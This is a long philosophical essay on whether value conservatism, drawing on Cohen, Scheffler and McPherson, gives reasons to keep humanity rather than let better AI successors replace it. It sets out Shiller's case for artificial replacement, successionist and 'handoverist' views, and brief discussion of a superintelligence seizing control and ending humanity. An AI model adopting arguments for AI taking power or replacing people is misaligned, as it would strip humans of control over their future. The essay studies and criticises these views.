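# Whether the value of what already exists gives reasons to keep human values rather than hand over to AI successors

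## The question and the terms it needs

Value conservatism is the view in moral philosophy that people have a reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something equally or more valuable. It has nothing to do with conservative parties. Philosophers usually discuss it with examples such as statues, colleges and friendships, but it also bears on a newer dispute about artificial intelligence. Successionists think it would be good, or right, for AI to take humanity's place. An AI successor is an artificial being that takes that place, whether or not any humans survive.

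We can apply both views to one imagined choice. Suppose humanity has a button. If people press it, they have fewer children, then none, but nobody dies early and the last humans live out comfortable lives. Over the same years, conscious AIs take up the land, energy and work that humans leave behind. By every standard we can state, these AIs' lives go somewhat better than human lives, and they behave somewhat better than humans do. People make the choice together, so no group presses the button on behalf of the rest.

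The philosopher Derek Shiller seriously proposed something close to this in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). Shiller thinks that once people can design artificial creatures that would have significantly better lives and use resources more efficiently, people should bring about their own extinction to make room for them. The proposal excludes force and suicide. Shiller pictures "generational replacement" or a "gradual petering out", in which the last humans have each other and their artificial progeny for company. The button case differs in that the successors are only somewhat better off. This small gain makes a good reason not to press easier to see, whereas a vast gain might lead someone to press despite having such a reason.

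The question is whether there is a reason not to press the button even if the successors would be no worse than us. Many familiar objections to an AI takeover assume that they would be worse, for example because they might feel nothing, treat people cruelly, or spend the future on something pointless. The button is described so that none of these objections applies. Shiller thinks doubt about artificial minds is very reasonable, especially about whether anyone could ever know that one existed, but points out that this doubt does not answer the moral question. A critic who relies on it would need a new argument if a better understanding of minds removed the doubt.

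Some people object on other grounds. In the forum post *why i am not a successionist*, the writer refuses to sterilise or kill family members so that "smarter, kinder, happier people" could replace them, and opposes AI succession out of the same preference for one's own kind. This refusal doesn't depend on the family being better than the replacements. But the family case is an imperfect guide to the button, because part of what repels us is the killing and forced sterilisation, which the button doesn't involve. Any remaining objection to the button has to come from the loss of humanity itself, or from what that loss would do to the people alive as it approaches.

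The choice is artificial, but the dispute behind it is current. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that the idea of letting AIs succeed humanity has gradually gained momentum in recent years. The journalist Sigal Samuel, quoted in Torres (2026), *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, describes successionists as people who think AI is "our rightful heir" and who would hand over the world even if humans then went extinct. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a milder view from someone building AI at a large laboratory, who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. The builder did not prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everybody dying. This differs from the button choice because the builder was comparing two losses, whereas people who leave the button alone give up only an improvement.

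### Values, bearers and reasons

Suppose a village has an old oak on its green that gives shade, looks beautiful and shelters birds. Overnight, a contractor could replace it with another full-grown tree that gives a little more shade, looks more beautiful and shelters more birds. Villagers who care only about how much shade, beauty and birdlife the green contains should accept. Many would refuse because they care about that particular oak, without claiming that it provides more of these things than the new tree would. Philosophers call the oak the bearer of value, meaning the particular thing that is valuable, and distinguish it from the amount of value it has.

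The philosopher Jacob Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, explains the opposite view by comparing value with mass. Replacing a three-gram object with another three-gram object loses no mass. On the conception of value that Nebel traces to G. E. Moore, goodness works the same way. Two equally good things contain the same quantity of goodness, so swapping one for the other loses nothing, and swapping either for something better gains value without losing any. Nebel finds a similar, older idea in a reading of Plato's *Symposium*, on which Diotima holds that all beautiful people share the same beauty and concludes that we should love beauty itself and not the people who have it.

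If people are containers of goodness in this sense, the case for pressing the button is that the successors hold more of it. Someone who rejects the container picture can resist that argument but still needs a reason not to press the button. Nebel agrees that we should care about valuable things and not merely about their value, but denies that this alone rules out replacing them. A villager might love the oak for itself and still be willing, with some sadness, to replace it with the better tree. A value conservative has to explain why caring about a thing gives us reason to keep it.

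That explanation will apply only to certain kinds of value. A thing has instrumental value when it is valuable for what it brings about, and final value when it is valuable for its own sake. Money has instrumental value. In Nebel's example, you pick up a ten-dollar bill just as one of your own blows away and lands in the hands of the stranger who dropped the first. Neither of you has anything to regret, because a bill matters only for what it can buy. But people who prize a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana value it for its own sake, rather than for its warmth, and a copy sewn from the same pattern would not have what they prize.

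The dress also shows why "final value" is a safer term than "intrinsic value", which many writers use. Strictly, a thing's intrinsic value depends on its inner properties. The dress can be valuable for its own sake, but it owes that value to its connection with Diana, which is not a property of the cloth. Some of what matters in human life may likewise owe part of its value to its history or to relations between particular people. If so, an AI could match or exceed every inner quality of a human being and still lack that part. As conscious beings with good lives, the successors would have final value too, so calling them tools would not settle whether to hand over to them.

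The term "pro tanto reason" is needed to say how much a positive answer would prove. A pro tanto reason counts in favour of an act, but other reasons can outweigh it, so a person can have one and still be obliged, all things considered, not to do the act. If the roots of the oak are breaking up the foundations of the village school, the villagers may be right to fell the tree. They still have a reason to keep it, which is why they can regret felling it without thinking that they made a mistake.

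So there might be a reason to leave the button alone that is still too weak to decide the matter. Value conservatives accept this. Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, which contains G. A. Cohen's main paper on the subject, describes Cohen's bias towards existing things as non-absolute. A large enough improvement would justify replacement. Someone could confidently answer yes to the question about the button and still have no idea how large that improvement would have to be.

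The philosophers G. A. Cohen and Samuel Scheffler developed the two accounts that matter most here. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), Cohen defended a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it. He distinguished particular valuing from personal valuing. A person who values a thing in the particular way values it as the very thing it is, and not only for the value in it. Personal valuing is valuing a thing because of its special relation to oneself.

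Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, starts from the people who value things. *The Afterlife* (Scheffler, 2012) argued that much of what people do would seem less worth doing if they knew that humanity would end soon after their own deaths. *Why worry about future generations?* (Scheffler, 2018) argued that our reasons for wanting human generations to continue come from our existing attachments and a disposition to preserve what we value, as well as from beneficence.

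### Four things that "keeping human values" can mean

People who say they want to keep human values may want any of four things, and the button threatens some of these more than others.

They may want to keep human beings, though even this is less definite than it looks. Torres points out that many people who reject replacement by AI still want posthumans to replace the biological species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of ourselves, such as people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. The button offers no such continuity, because its successors are new beings rather than transformed people.

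They may want to keep the things that humans value. Scheffler uses "things" broadly, to cover institutions, practices, activities and ways of life as well as physical objects. A cathedral, a Sunday football league and the custom of reading to children at bedtime are all things in this sense.

They may want the human practice of valuing to go on, so that someone still loves, admires and mourns in roughly the way people do now. Scheffler distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. Valuing includes the belief, but a person who values something is also open to a range of emotions about it, feels that those emotions are deserved, and treats facts about the thing as reasons when deciding what to do. Nebel, for example, admits to not valuing opera but accepts that there is some reason to preserve it. An AI could have the same attitude to everything humans have made. It could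 hold correct beliefs about what is worth keeping, and keep it, without any of it mattering to the AI in the way it mattered to us.

Finally, they may want human standards to stay in force. Human ideas of what is fair, cruel, beautiful or a waste of time would then continue to determine what happens, rather than survive only as a record of what a former species believed.

Preserving what humans value is different from preserving the practice of valuing it, and both are different from preserving humans. For example, AIs could keep every string quartet score and every old violin in perfect condition, and perform all of Haydn on a fixed schedule, without any player or listener ever being moved. They would have preserved something humans value but not the valuing. If the AIs instead fell in love with the music, argued over tempi and grieved when a cello burned, the quartets would survive along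 with something very like the human practice of valuing them, even with no humans left.

In a third version of the story, humans live. They play quartets at home and care about them as much as ever, but an AI with ultimate control decides which concert halls and music schools stay open, using standards that no human shares. The people, the music and the valuing all remain, but human standards no longer have authority. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should hand over control to an all-powerful AI, which would then have the final say over the direction of the species. That could turn out like the third story, although a ruling AI might also choose to govern by human standards. Humans might also survive only in small numbers. Shiller is willing to leave a token number of people in small communities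 for the sake of diversity, and to devote the vast majority of resources to artificial creatures.

Pressing the button would certainly end the human species, but the description leaves open what would happen to the quartets, the practice of valuing and human standards. The successors do better by all of those standards, but they could do so without being guided by them. A visitor who has never heard of a village's rules may happen to break none of them, and may behave quite differently next week. Similarly, the successors might satisfy our standards on the day they take over and later adopt others. Human standards also change, so anyone who wants to keep them in force needs to say which changes count as a loss.

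One way people already try to keep all of this together is to join traditions, which Scheffler defines as practices whose organising purpose is to preserve what is valued beyond the life of any individual or generation. Participants can see themselves as custodians of values that will one day belong to their successors. Scheffler describes these successors as people who will share our values, so an AI that shared them would fit part of the description.

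### Why it is risky to rest the case on our values being correct

The most direct defence of human values is that they are correct, so abandoning them would be a mistake. An evolutionary debunking argument against such a claim starts from an explanation of why we make a value judgement that works equally well whether or not the judgement is true. Creatures that favoured their own offspring and group tended to leave more descendants, so natural selection would have given us the conviction that our own kind matters specially even if it did not. A kitchen scale that always reads two kilos may sometimes be right, but its reading is no evidence of weight. If our conviction arose in a similar way, it is poor evidence that human values are correct, and the defence loses its main support. Shiller makes a related charge, treating attachment to our own species as a source of bias, alongside attachments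 to sex, subculture and race.

A defence of human values is less exposed to debunking if it claims less. *why i am not a successionist* accepts the debunker's explanation, saying that the preference for one's own kind is "hardwired in me from biology", but it presents this as a preference and not as a discovery about what is valuable. Scheffler says something similar about our wish for people we care about to outlive us. An evolutionary explanation would not show that the wish isn't genuine, just as an evolutionary explanation of parental love doesn't show that it isn't really love. That is right, but it establishes only that we have the attachment. A debunker can agree and still ask whether the attachment gives us any reason to act on it.

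One response is to refuse the demand for a justification. In the forum discussion *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, one contributor says that people may have goals "just because you have them", without defending them in "objective" language, and may protect their own lineage even if somebody proved that another arrangement was better. Another contributor finds this a bit self-defeating, and asks what follows if the argument has itself "proved" that a future with humans in power is the better one. Another problem is that a goal held without justification explains why the person who has it will not press the button, but gives no reason to refrain to someone who lacks the goal and is undecided. Cohen and Scheffler both hope to offer that person a reason. Cohen points to the value of what exists, and Scheffler points to attachments the person probably already has.

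## The case for letting better successors replace us

Someone undecided about the button also has reasons to press it. Shiller states them most carefully, and without special enthusiasm for machines. The argument starts from the common belief that we owe something to those who will live after us.

### From not harming the future to improving it

Suppose a country keeps burning coal because it is cheap, and this causes great suffering for the people who live there two centuries later. A different energy policy would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so different people would have been born by then. Those who suffer can't say they would have been better off under the other policy, because they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think the country acted wrongly, and Shiller turns that judgement into a Future Nonmaleficence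 Principle, under which we should not improve our own well-being if doing so harms future generations far more than it benefits us, even if our choice affects who those generations will be.

The Future Beneficence Principle is more demanding. It says we should make a comparatively small sacrifice if doing so would make later generations much better off, again even if different beings exist as a result. Many people would accept the principle about harm but hesitate over the one about benefit, because harming someone usually seems worse than failing to help. Shiller replies that this contrast is hard to draw for the far future. If I break your leg, I leave you worse off than you would have been, but nobody in the coal case is worse off in that way. Our only objection to the country is that it chose a future with less well-being over one with more, and the same objection applies to people who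 turn down the chance of a much better future.

There is also a practical argument for treating harms and benefits alike. Almost any large policy will do some good and some harm in the far future. If we counted only the harms, we might have to reject policies that were good on the whole.

A critic could say that we may leave the future on its present course but must not push it onto a worse one. Shiller doubts that the future has a course independent of what we choose. That doubt is weaker in the button case, where the obvious default is that nobody presses it and people go on having children. The critic would still have to explain why this default deserves protection, which value conservatives are trying to do.

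### From a better future to a future without us

Shiller moves from this duty to replacement by assuming that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose. These creatures could fall in love, or write novels full of existential self-doubt. Shiller defends this assumption only briefly. Engineers already copy the main functions of neurons with increasing success, so enough artificial neurons in the right structure should produce a creature that acts as we do. We would then be under considerable pressure to think that it also had experiences.

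Supporters of replacement also assume that designers could fairly easily leave out human vices. Natural selection favoured traits that kept our ancestors alive, whether or not those traits made them happy. We inherited ageing bodies, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy, and a designer would not need to copy them.

The whole argument then runs as follows:

1. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations where this costs us comparatively little, even if different beings exist as a result.
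2. We will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are significantly better than ours and who make more efficient use of land, energy and materials.
3. Humanity can die out gradually and in comfort, so making room for these beings would cost us comparatively little.
4. Once we can create them, we should therefore bring about our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

Shiller compares this with Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should select, from the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, that principle already seems to favour the artificial child. But it covers only the next generation. A lasting utopia would benefit every later generation too, which makes the reason for creating it much stronger.

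Shiller calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but leaves open whether it is an obligation and allows that individuals may have a right to keep having children. Shiller goes further than most successionists in finding it about as plausible that we should also end all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

Cohen and Scheffler disagree with different parts of this argument. Under the first premise, well-being is the only gain that counts, and only our own losses can weigh against it. If an existing thing's value gives us a reason to keep it, as Cohen thinks, the premise leaves out that reason. Scheffler's work bears on the third premise, because people who know that humanity is ending may lose more than their material comfort suggests.

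The first premise also applies only when the improvement is large. The successors in the button case are only somewhat better off than we are, so someone could accept everything in Shiller's paper and still not press the button.

### The objections Shiller answers

One objection, which Shiller largely grants, is that human lives are good partly because they are imperfect. A life in which we got whatever we wanted might be happy but meaningless, and an obstacle may need some risk of failure to be worth overcoming. But designers could give artificial creatures obstacles too, including death and bad luck in love. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the amount of misery that makes a life go best. We don't act as if it had. For example, we don't teach children to manage money badly so that they will value solvency more later.

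Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead. Shiller expects this to be harder than creating new beings from scratch, because our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair and our characters depend on a complex mix of genes and environment. He adds that even perfected humans would need food and a lot of space. His claim about difficulty is a forecast about technology and could be wrong. The case for replacement would then rest mainly on efficiency, and many people who would accept being replaced by happier beings might not accept being replaced by beings that only needed fewer resources.

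The last objection is that we should preserve humans, as we protect gorillas and blue whales, because they make the world more varied. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than humans do, that humanity has done great damage to natural variety, and that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings just to add variety.

These replies work well because each objector names a good that humans supply, such as struggle or variety, and Shiller can answer by describing successors who would supply more of it. But people who want to save the blue whale would not usually settle for a wider range of synthetic sea creatures. Shiller lists the idea that our value cannot easily be replaced as one of the natural places to disagree, and admits that the paper may have overlooked some version of it. The only other candidate Shiller considers is naturalness, which he dismisses as an ad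 hoc choice of chief virtue. He does not consider Cohen's denial that people are mere vessels of value.

### Why total utilitarians should press the button

Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, counting everyone who ever lives. On this view, even a slightly larger sum is enough to favour replacing humans with AIs. Suppose, for illustration, that the Earth can support ten billion people in each century and each life contains 50 units of well-being, for a total of 500 billion units per century. Replacing them with ten billion AIs with 51 units each would raise the total to 510 billion. If each AI also needed only half the resources of a human, there could be twenty billion of them, and the total would be 1,020 billion.

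This may seem odd, because people who reason in this way are often the most alarmed about human extinction, since so many people could live in the future. One estimate popular among longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, is that the universe could hold at least 10^58 people, most of them digital people living in computer simulations. Anyone who mourns the loss of that future can hardly object to successors for being digital.

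Matthew Barnett has made this point to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often want to delay AI to reduce the risk of extinction. The usual argument about a vast lost future applies to an asteroid that killed everyone, because it might leave no civilisation at all, but it does not carry over to an AI takeover, which could leave a universe populated by AIs. Barnett concludes that people who treat the two alike are relying on a preference for the human species. He grants that utilitarians could still favour delay if they expected the AIs to be unconscious or to cause great suffering, but the button case excludes both possibilities.

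Barnett thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, and is partial to family, friends and many other living people. But Barnett rejects any further loyalty to the species, since every generation dies and gives way to another anyway. One critic replied that children share much of their parents' values and AIs probably would not. Barnett answered that our data and training methods will shape the AIs that people actually build.

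To show how little most people care about the species, Barnett imagines two futures. In one, everybody now alive gets an extra hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everybody has two brutal years and a painful death, and then a new set of humans takes over. Barnett suspects that most people would choose the first. They probably would, but they could still see a strong reason to preserve humanity and think that a century of happiness for eight billion people outweighs it. The button would be a better test, because the people alive gain nothing by pressing it.

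### Where value conservatism fits

In 2025 Émile Torres sorted views about extinction by superintelligent AI into equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionist views. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad insofar as it made people suffer or die early, but they disagree about whether anything else matters. Torres explains the disagreement by distinguishing the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct.

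Three views of human extinction differ on what happens when a catastrophe that has grown worse with each death over a week kills the last person. Equivalence theorists think it stops getting worse, because only the suffering and early deaths were bad. Further-loss theorists think it suddenly gets much worse, because future happiness, unfinished science or the arts are now lost too. Pro-extinctionists think things start to improve, perhaps because human misery or damage to nature has ended, though most of them still condemn the killing. Torres is, with qualifications, an equivalence theorist.

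Total utilitarians are further-loss theorists about the asteroid but pro-extinctionists about the button, because in the button case the world after human extinction would contain more well-being. Equivalence theorists would find little wrong with pressing the button, since nobody would die early, unless the approaching end caused distress. Some writers would deny that pressing it causes human extinction at all. Nick Bostrom, for example, has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include the AIs. But that definition doesn't settle whether we should regret being replaced by them.

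Value conservatism is an unusual further-loss view. Most further-loss theorists worry about good things that would never come to exist, many of which good successors could supply by living happy lives and finishing our science. Value conservatives worry about losing particular good things that already exist, and a better successor does not bring those back. Torres counts Scheffler's link between valuing things and wanting them to last among the further losses. Scheffler also claims that people would lose heart if humanity were about to end, and even an equivalence theorist could take this into account because it concerns the process of going extinct.

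### Successionists in their own words

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, is probably the most distinguished defender of succession. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates and won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

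Even if all of that is true, it doesn't follow that succession would be good. Patel accepted all four steps and still wanted to steer what comes next. The first step also doesn't apply in the button case, since people there do decide together.

Sutton makes a separate case that succession would be good. Sutton thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", sees the move from copied life to designed life as one of the four great stages of the universe, and warns against feeling entitled to the future because we were here first. Sutton also thinks we can choose whether to regard the AIs as our offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship would not settle the matter, because the Nazis were human and we would not want to hand power to them. Sutton agreed that people should seek voluntary change, which fits the terms of the button.

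Sutton's *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, takes a bolder tone and recommends embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his earlier remarks that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. When the journalist David A. Price asked about AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. A value conservative can agree with that, because people can love the village oak without thinking oak DNA is sacred.

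Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast *The Trajectory*, is more selective about successors. His notes in *Joscha Bach* describe a series of interviews about "the kinds of posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future", and "deserve" implies that some successors would not be worthy. He also uses the show to ask "what's after man", as he writes in *Joe Carlsmith*, though the successor in that episode's title is a wiser, AI-powered civilisation, which could include humans.

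David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes Faggella to believe that we have a moral duty to produce a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro no longer believes in replacement but still finds the arguments for it compelling. One of them is that humans are organic machines, so there is no scientific reason why we must always be superior to artificial ones. This supports Shiller's assumption about what people will be able to build, but it doesn't settle whether we should make way for it.

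### The dispute in autumn 2026

On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) reports that many readers took Musk to be endorsing replacement, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the post terrifying. The metaphor does suggest replacement, though Musk does not mention in the post what should happen to humans afterwards. Teslo found the apparent change of view striking, because Musk became interested in AI partly to fight the successionism of Google's co-founder Larry Page.

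The next day Torres complained that the label "AI successionism" is dangerously misleading, because readers may think it covers everyone in Silicon Valley who is content to see our species end. It leaves out people who want to turn themselves into posthumans, such as Peter Thiel. Torres (2025) recounts in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that when an interviewer asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, he hesitated at length, said yes, and then said he hoped for a radical transformation of our bodies and minds.

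Torres distinguishes a replacement view from a coexistence view, on which posthumans arrive and ordinary humans stay. Torres thinks coexistence is implausible because posthumans would have no use for us and could put our resources to purposes they considered better. This is similar to Shiller's point about efficiency, but stated as a prediction. The complaint about the label is fair, but the prediction doesn't show that people who hope for coexistence secretly want extinction. Torres counts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the pro-extinctionists partly for writing that uploaded minds might help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", but concedes that Amodei would probably never publicly say that our species should die out. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, claims inside knowledge from ten years in the movement. That makes the testimony worth hearing, but it isn't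 enough to establish what particular people privately want.

In November, attention shifted from extinction to control. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, described a mood of resignation in which people already considered it ambitious to keep humanity alive. Teslo had overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but judged that successionism was uncommon and that most people there wanted humanity to survive. More people accepted handing control to AI than accepted extinction. Even the optimists Teslo met had little idea what purpose people would have after a handover. This is one newcomer's impression, and the resignation mostly concerns what people think they can still prevent.

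The essay spread quickly, and on 16 November the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the word "handoverism" to a much larger audience, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. Opponents of succession had been organising their case for some months. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the former member of Congress Brad Carson says, "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun said a minority view could matter so much because very few people can build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs may shape decisions for everybody.

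Some critics explain successionism psychologically. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* treats it as one way for people to relieve the tension between working on AI and believing that it may end in disaster. People who believe our replacement would be a good thing have less to feel uneasy about. This may well be true of some people, but Shiller's premises could be correct regardless of the comfort anyone takes from them.

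### The reply that real successors would be worse

The most common reply to successionists is that the AIs we are likely to get would not be worthy successors. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, a supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a strong version of this reply. Yudkowsky and Soares care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and want none of the things we want. But they expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to be bad even by that standard. It might not be conscious. If it were, it would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds, and it might use its head start to prevent any other civilisation from arising.

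Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI kills everyone and turns the galaxies into endless puppet shows. The shows are intricate and no two are alike, but they have no audience, and the AI never felt anything. This should worry anyone who hoped that any sufficiently clever successor would make the future valuable. Barnett thinks we know too little to presume that AI civilisation would be either worse or better than ours. But such uncertainty is hardly a reason to make an irreversible change, and that reply may be enough for anyone deciding whether to build superintelligence now.

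The parable doesn't help with the button, where the successors are conscious, live good lives and behave better than we do. Shiller could accept the whole parable and answer that we should wait until we can build something better. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with part of that answer. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day, they endorse creating minds that surpass us, and they think locking civilisation into twenty-first-century values for ever would be dystopian. They call wiping out humanity a tragedy in its own right, but their reason is that it would mean killing everyone who stood in the way. They don't explain what would be tragic about an end that people chose together and lived through in comfort.

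## Cohen: keeping valuable things that already exist

G. A. Cohen gave an account of what a painless replacement can destroy in *Rescuing Conservatism*, the last philosophical paper he finished before his death in 2009. Cohen was a socialist who wrote on Marx and equality and held a chair at All Souls College, Oxford. A proposal that the college accept outside money prompted him to write the paper, as Michael Otsuka recounts in the *Editor's Preface* to *Finding Oneself in the Other*.

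Cohen thought it would be a mistake to change All Souls in a way that destroyed the college's identity, even if the change made it better at promoting research. He accepted changes that preserved its identity. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) quotes his wish that the college remain "what (but not therefore exactly *as*) it is". In the paper's examples, replacing quills with typewriters and then computers would not threaten the college's identity, but turning the chapel into a gym would.

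People sympathetic to the paper feared that readers would mock it as an Oxford fellow's defence of a comfortable life, so Cohen agreed to replace All Souls, his own college, with a fictional liberal arts college. Otsuka restored All Souls when editing the collection, partly to preserve something valuable that might otherwise be lost. The worry was reasonable, because a fellow who loves the college has a reason to keep it that a stranger lacks, and Cohen wanted to show that the stranger has a reason too.

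### The statue and the vessel

Conservatives in Cohen's sense "sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value", which is why he calls conservatism an expensive taste. Someone who keeps an old building because it is better than the proposed new one is not being conservative in this sense. Similarly, people who oppose AI successors because they think humans are worth more are not using Cohen's argument, which applies when they accept that the successors would be better.

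Cohen's main example is a fine statue. You could have a somewhat better one, but only by destroying the original. If you happily make the exchange, Cohen thinks you mistreat the first statue, because you treat it as having had only "the merely instrumental value of being a vessel of aesthetic value". The argument behind the example has four steps:

1. If an existing thing has intrinsic value, it deserves to be cherished for itself.
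2. Nobody cherishes a thing while seeing no reason to regret its destruction.
3. People who care only about how much value there is have no reason for regret when something at least as good takes the thing's place.
4. Such people therefore fail to treat valuable things as they deserve, and it is right to have some bias in favour of keeping what exists.

Cohen uses "intrinsic value" to mean what we have been calling final value. He supports the second step with a point about the word "cherish". When you buy a painting, you can properly say that you will value it until something better comes along. If you said that you will cherish it until something better comes along, that might be a correct prediction, but it could not express a decision to cherish the painting.

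The word "happily" matters here, because a person who exchanges the statues with sorrow does not treat the first one as a mere vessel. The example is therefore most directly an objection to an attitude. To get a reason against the exchange itself, we have to add that whatever makes a loss regrettable afterwards is also a reason not to cause it. This is plausible in ordinary cases. If I would regret breaking your vase, I have a reason to be careful with it. But Nebel gives counterexamples in which people can replace a thing they value for its own sake without wronging it.

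One might also doubt that the old statue is less valuable. Sass explains in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* how people who judge acts only by the value of their results could agree with Cohen in many of his cases. They can count a thing's historical significance as part of its value, and keep the original because its history makes it worth more. Many arguments for saving old buildings probably work like this. This reasoning would not justify keeping human values in the button case, because we have stipulated that the successors' world is better on the whole.

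Cohen wanted a reason that didn't depend on history. He thought there is a reason not to destroy a picture and use its pigment for a better one, even if the picture was painted only five minutes ago. Few people will feel this reason strongly. Pugh and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two cases. In one, Michelangelo's *David* is made of a material so rare that he could make an even better sculpture, *Eve*, only by destroying *David*. In the other, he has enough left over to make *Eve* too, but as soon as he finishes it he thinks of a still better sculpture that would need *Eve*'s material. It seems much easier to justify destroying the new *Eve* than the old *David*, although both exist and are beautiful.

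They conclude that a thing often seems irreplaceable more because of our long history with it than because it exists. That seems right. It weakens Cohen's claim about existence, but it barely weakens the case for keeping humanity, which has a long history, as *David* does and a freshly painted picture does not.

### Human beings as particular valuable things

Particular valuing, the first of Cohen's three strands, doesn't require a personal connection to the thing valued. His examples include works of art, buildings and the college, and he allows that keeping them may be the wrong decision. A conservative can believe it was right to build the greatest building ever in place of an old one, and still feel distraught about the old one. Cohen also finds this attitude in love songs. We want people to love us as the particular people who have our virtues, and not merely for having them, since someone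 else could have them to a greater degree.

Cohen applied this strand to humanity only briefly. He wrote that one reason to preserve human beings is "that they are creatures that exhibit a certain form of value", but he did not say what form. He also imagined a genetic manipulation that could eliminate envy, and said he would not want to eliminate all our bad features. He conjectured that this was partly because they belong to "the package that makes human beings the particular valuable creatures" we cherish.

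If this is right, this strand of Cohen's argument would justify keeping human beings, with many of their faults, for reasons that anyone could recognise. Visitors from another planet who found only the successors would have reason to regret that humans were gone, and so would the successors themselves. Pugh and colleagues point out that the argument doesn't depend on evolution having given us an especially good nature. If it had given us a different valuable nature, that one would have been worth preserving instead.

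The same impartiality means the strand does not favour humans over other valuable things. Gorillas and coral reefs also have a claim to be kept, and so would conscious AIs once they existed. Cohen's argument could therefore one day give people a reason not to replace their AIs with better ones.

### Human beings as our own

Cohen's example of personal valuing is his eraser, which he valued for its history and its relation to him, regardless of its worth as an eraser. He thought we form such attachments because we need to belong to something, and so need some things to belong to us. Pugh and colleagues use the example of a bride who keeps her wedding dress. A more beautiful and expensive dress would be no substitute, because it isn't the one she got married in.

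In humanity's case, Cohen states the additional reason only briefly, saying that human beings "are us". Pugh and colleagues suggest reading this collectively. People share a biological history that made them what they are, and they can value human nature, faults included, as the result of that history. On this reading the reason applies to the button, which would bring human nature to an end. It would not apply if Cohen meant only that each of us values our own characteristics, because the button changes nobody. The collective reading goes beyond Cohen's brief remark, and Pugh and colleagues doubt that the idea of a human nature is clear enough to support much of an argument.

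Personal valuing gives reasons to fewer people than particular valuing does. An alien would have no personal reason to mourn us, just as a stranger has none to save Cohen's eraser. This hardly matters in the button case, because everyone who takes part in the decision is human. It matters more that some of these people may not feel attached to humanity. Cohen can tell those who love humanity that their love is a reason to keep it, but he can tell the others only that humans are worth keeping anyway, which is a claim from the first strand.

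The relation could also come to include AIs. If people made the successors and brought them up on human books and conversation, they might say the successors were theirs too. They would then have personal reasons both to keep human values and to hand over to the successors, though it would be strange for parents to think that a new child made the loss of their first unimportant.

### Accepting the given

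The third strand is the idea that we should accept some things as given, and that "not everything can, or should, be shaped to our aims". Cohen calls the attitude of mastery over everything repugnant and, at the limit, insane. He imagines a man who checks his remaining flesh, including parts of his brain, and replaces whatever is defective with perfect artificial substitutes. Much of the man is already artificial. Cohen calls this "a ghastly scenario" and takes the usual reaction to it as evidence that everybody is conservative to some degree.

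He also connects the strand with the story of Gethsemane, in which Jesus asks God to spare him the suffering to come and then accepts God's will. Cohen is interested in the idea of giving up striving for a better state. He admits that nobody has yet worked out how this idea connects to his conservatism, and sets the whole strand aside as "too deep to explore here".

The philosopher David McPherson argues in *Existential Conservatism* that accepting the given is the basis of the other two strands, because the particular things we value and the things we are attached to are all part of the given world. That world includes nature, human nature, and what earlier generations handed down, such as institutions, works of art and moral precepts. An existential conservative looks for what is good in the world, and is grateful for it, before working out how to improve the world. McPherson contrasts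 existential conservatives with radical progressives, who judge the world against an imagined future, and with people who judge it against a lost golden age.

McPherson explains two claims that Cohen left undeveloped. The first is that refusing to accept anything as given conflicts with our "spiritual requirements". We need to be able to affirm that life is worthwhile despite evil and suffering, and people who make this depend on reaching an ideal will always be disappointed by the actual world. The second is that universal mastery is insane. If everything is open to change, nothing is important enough to limit our choices, so it is hard to see why any choice matters. McPherson draws on Michael Sandel's objection to genetic engineering, that parents who regard a child as a product of their will can no longer appreciate the child as a gift.

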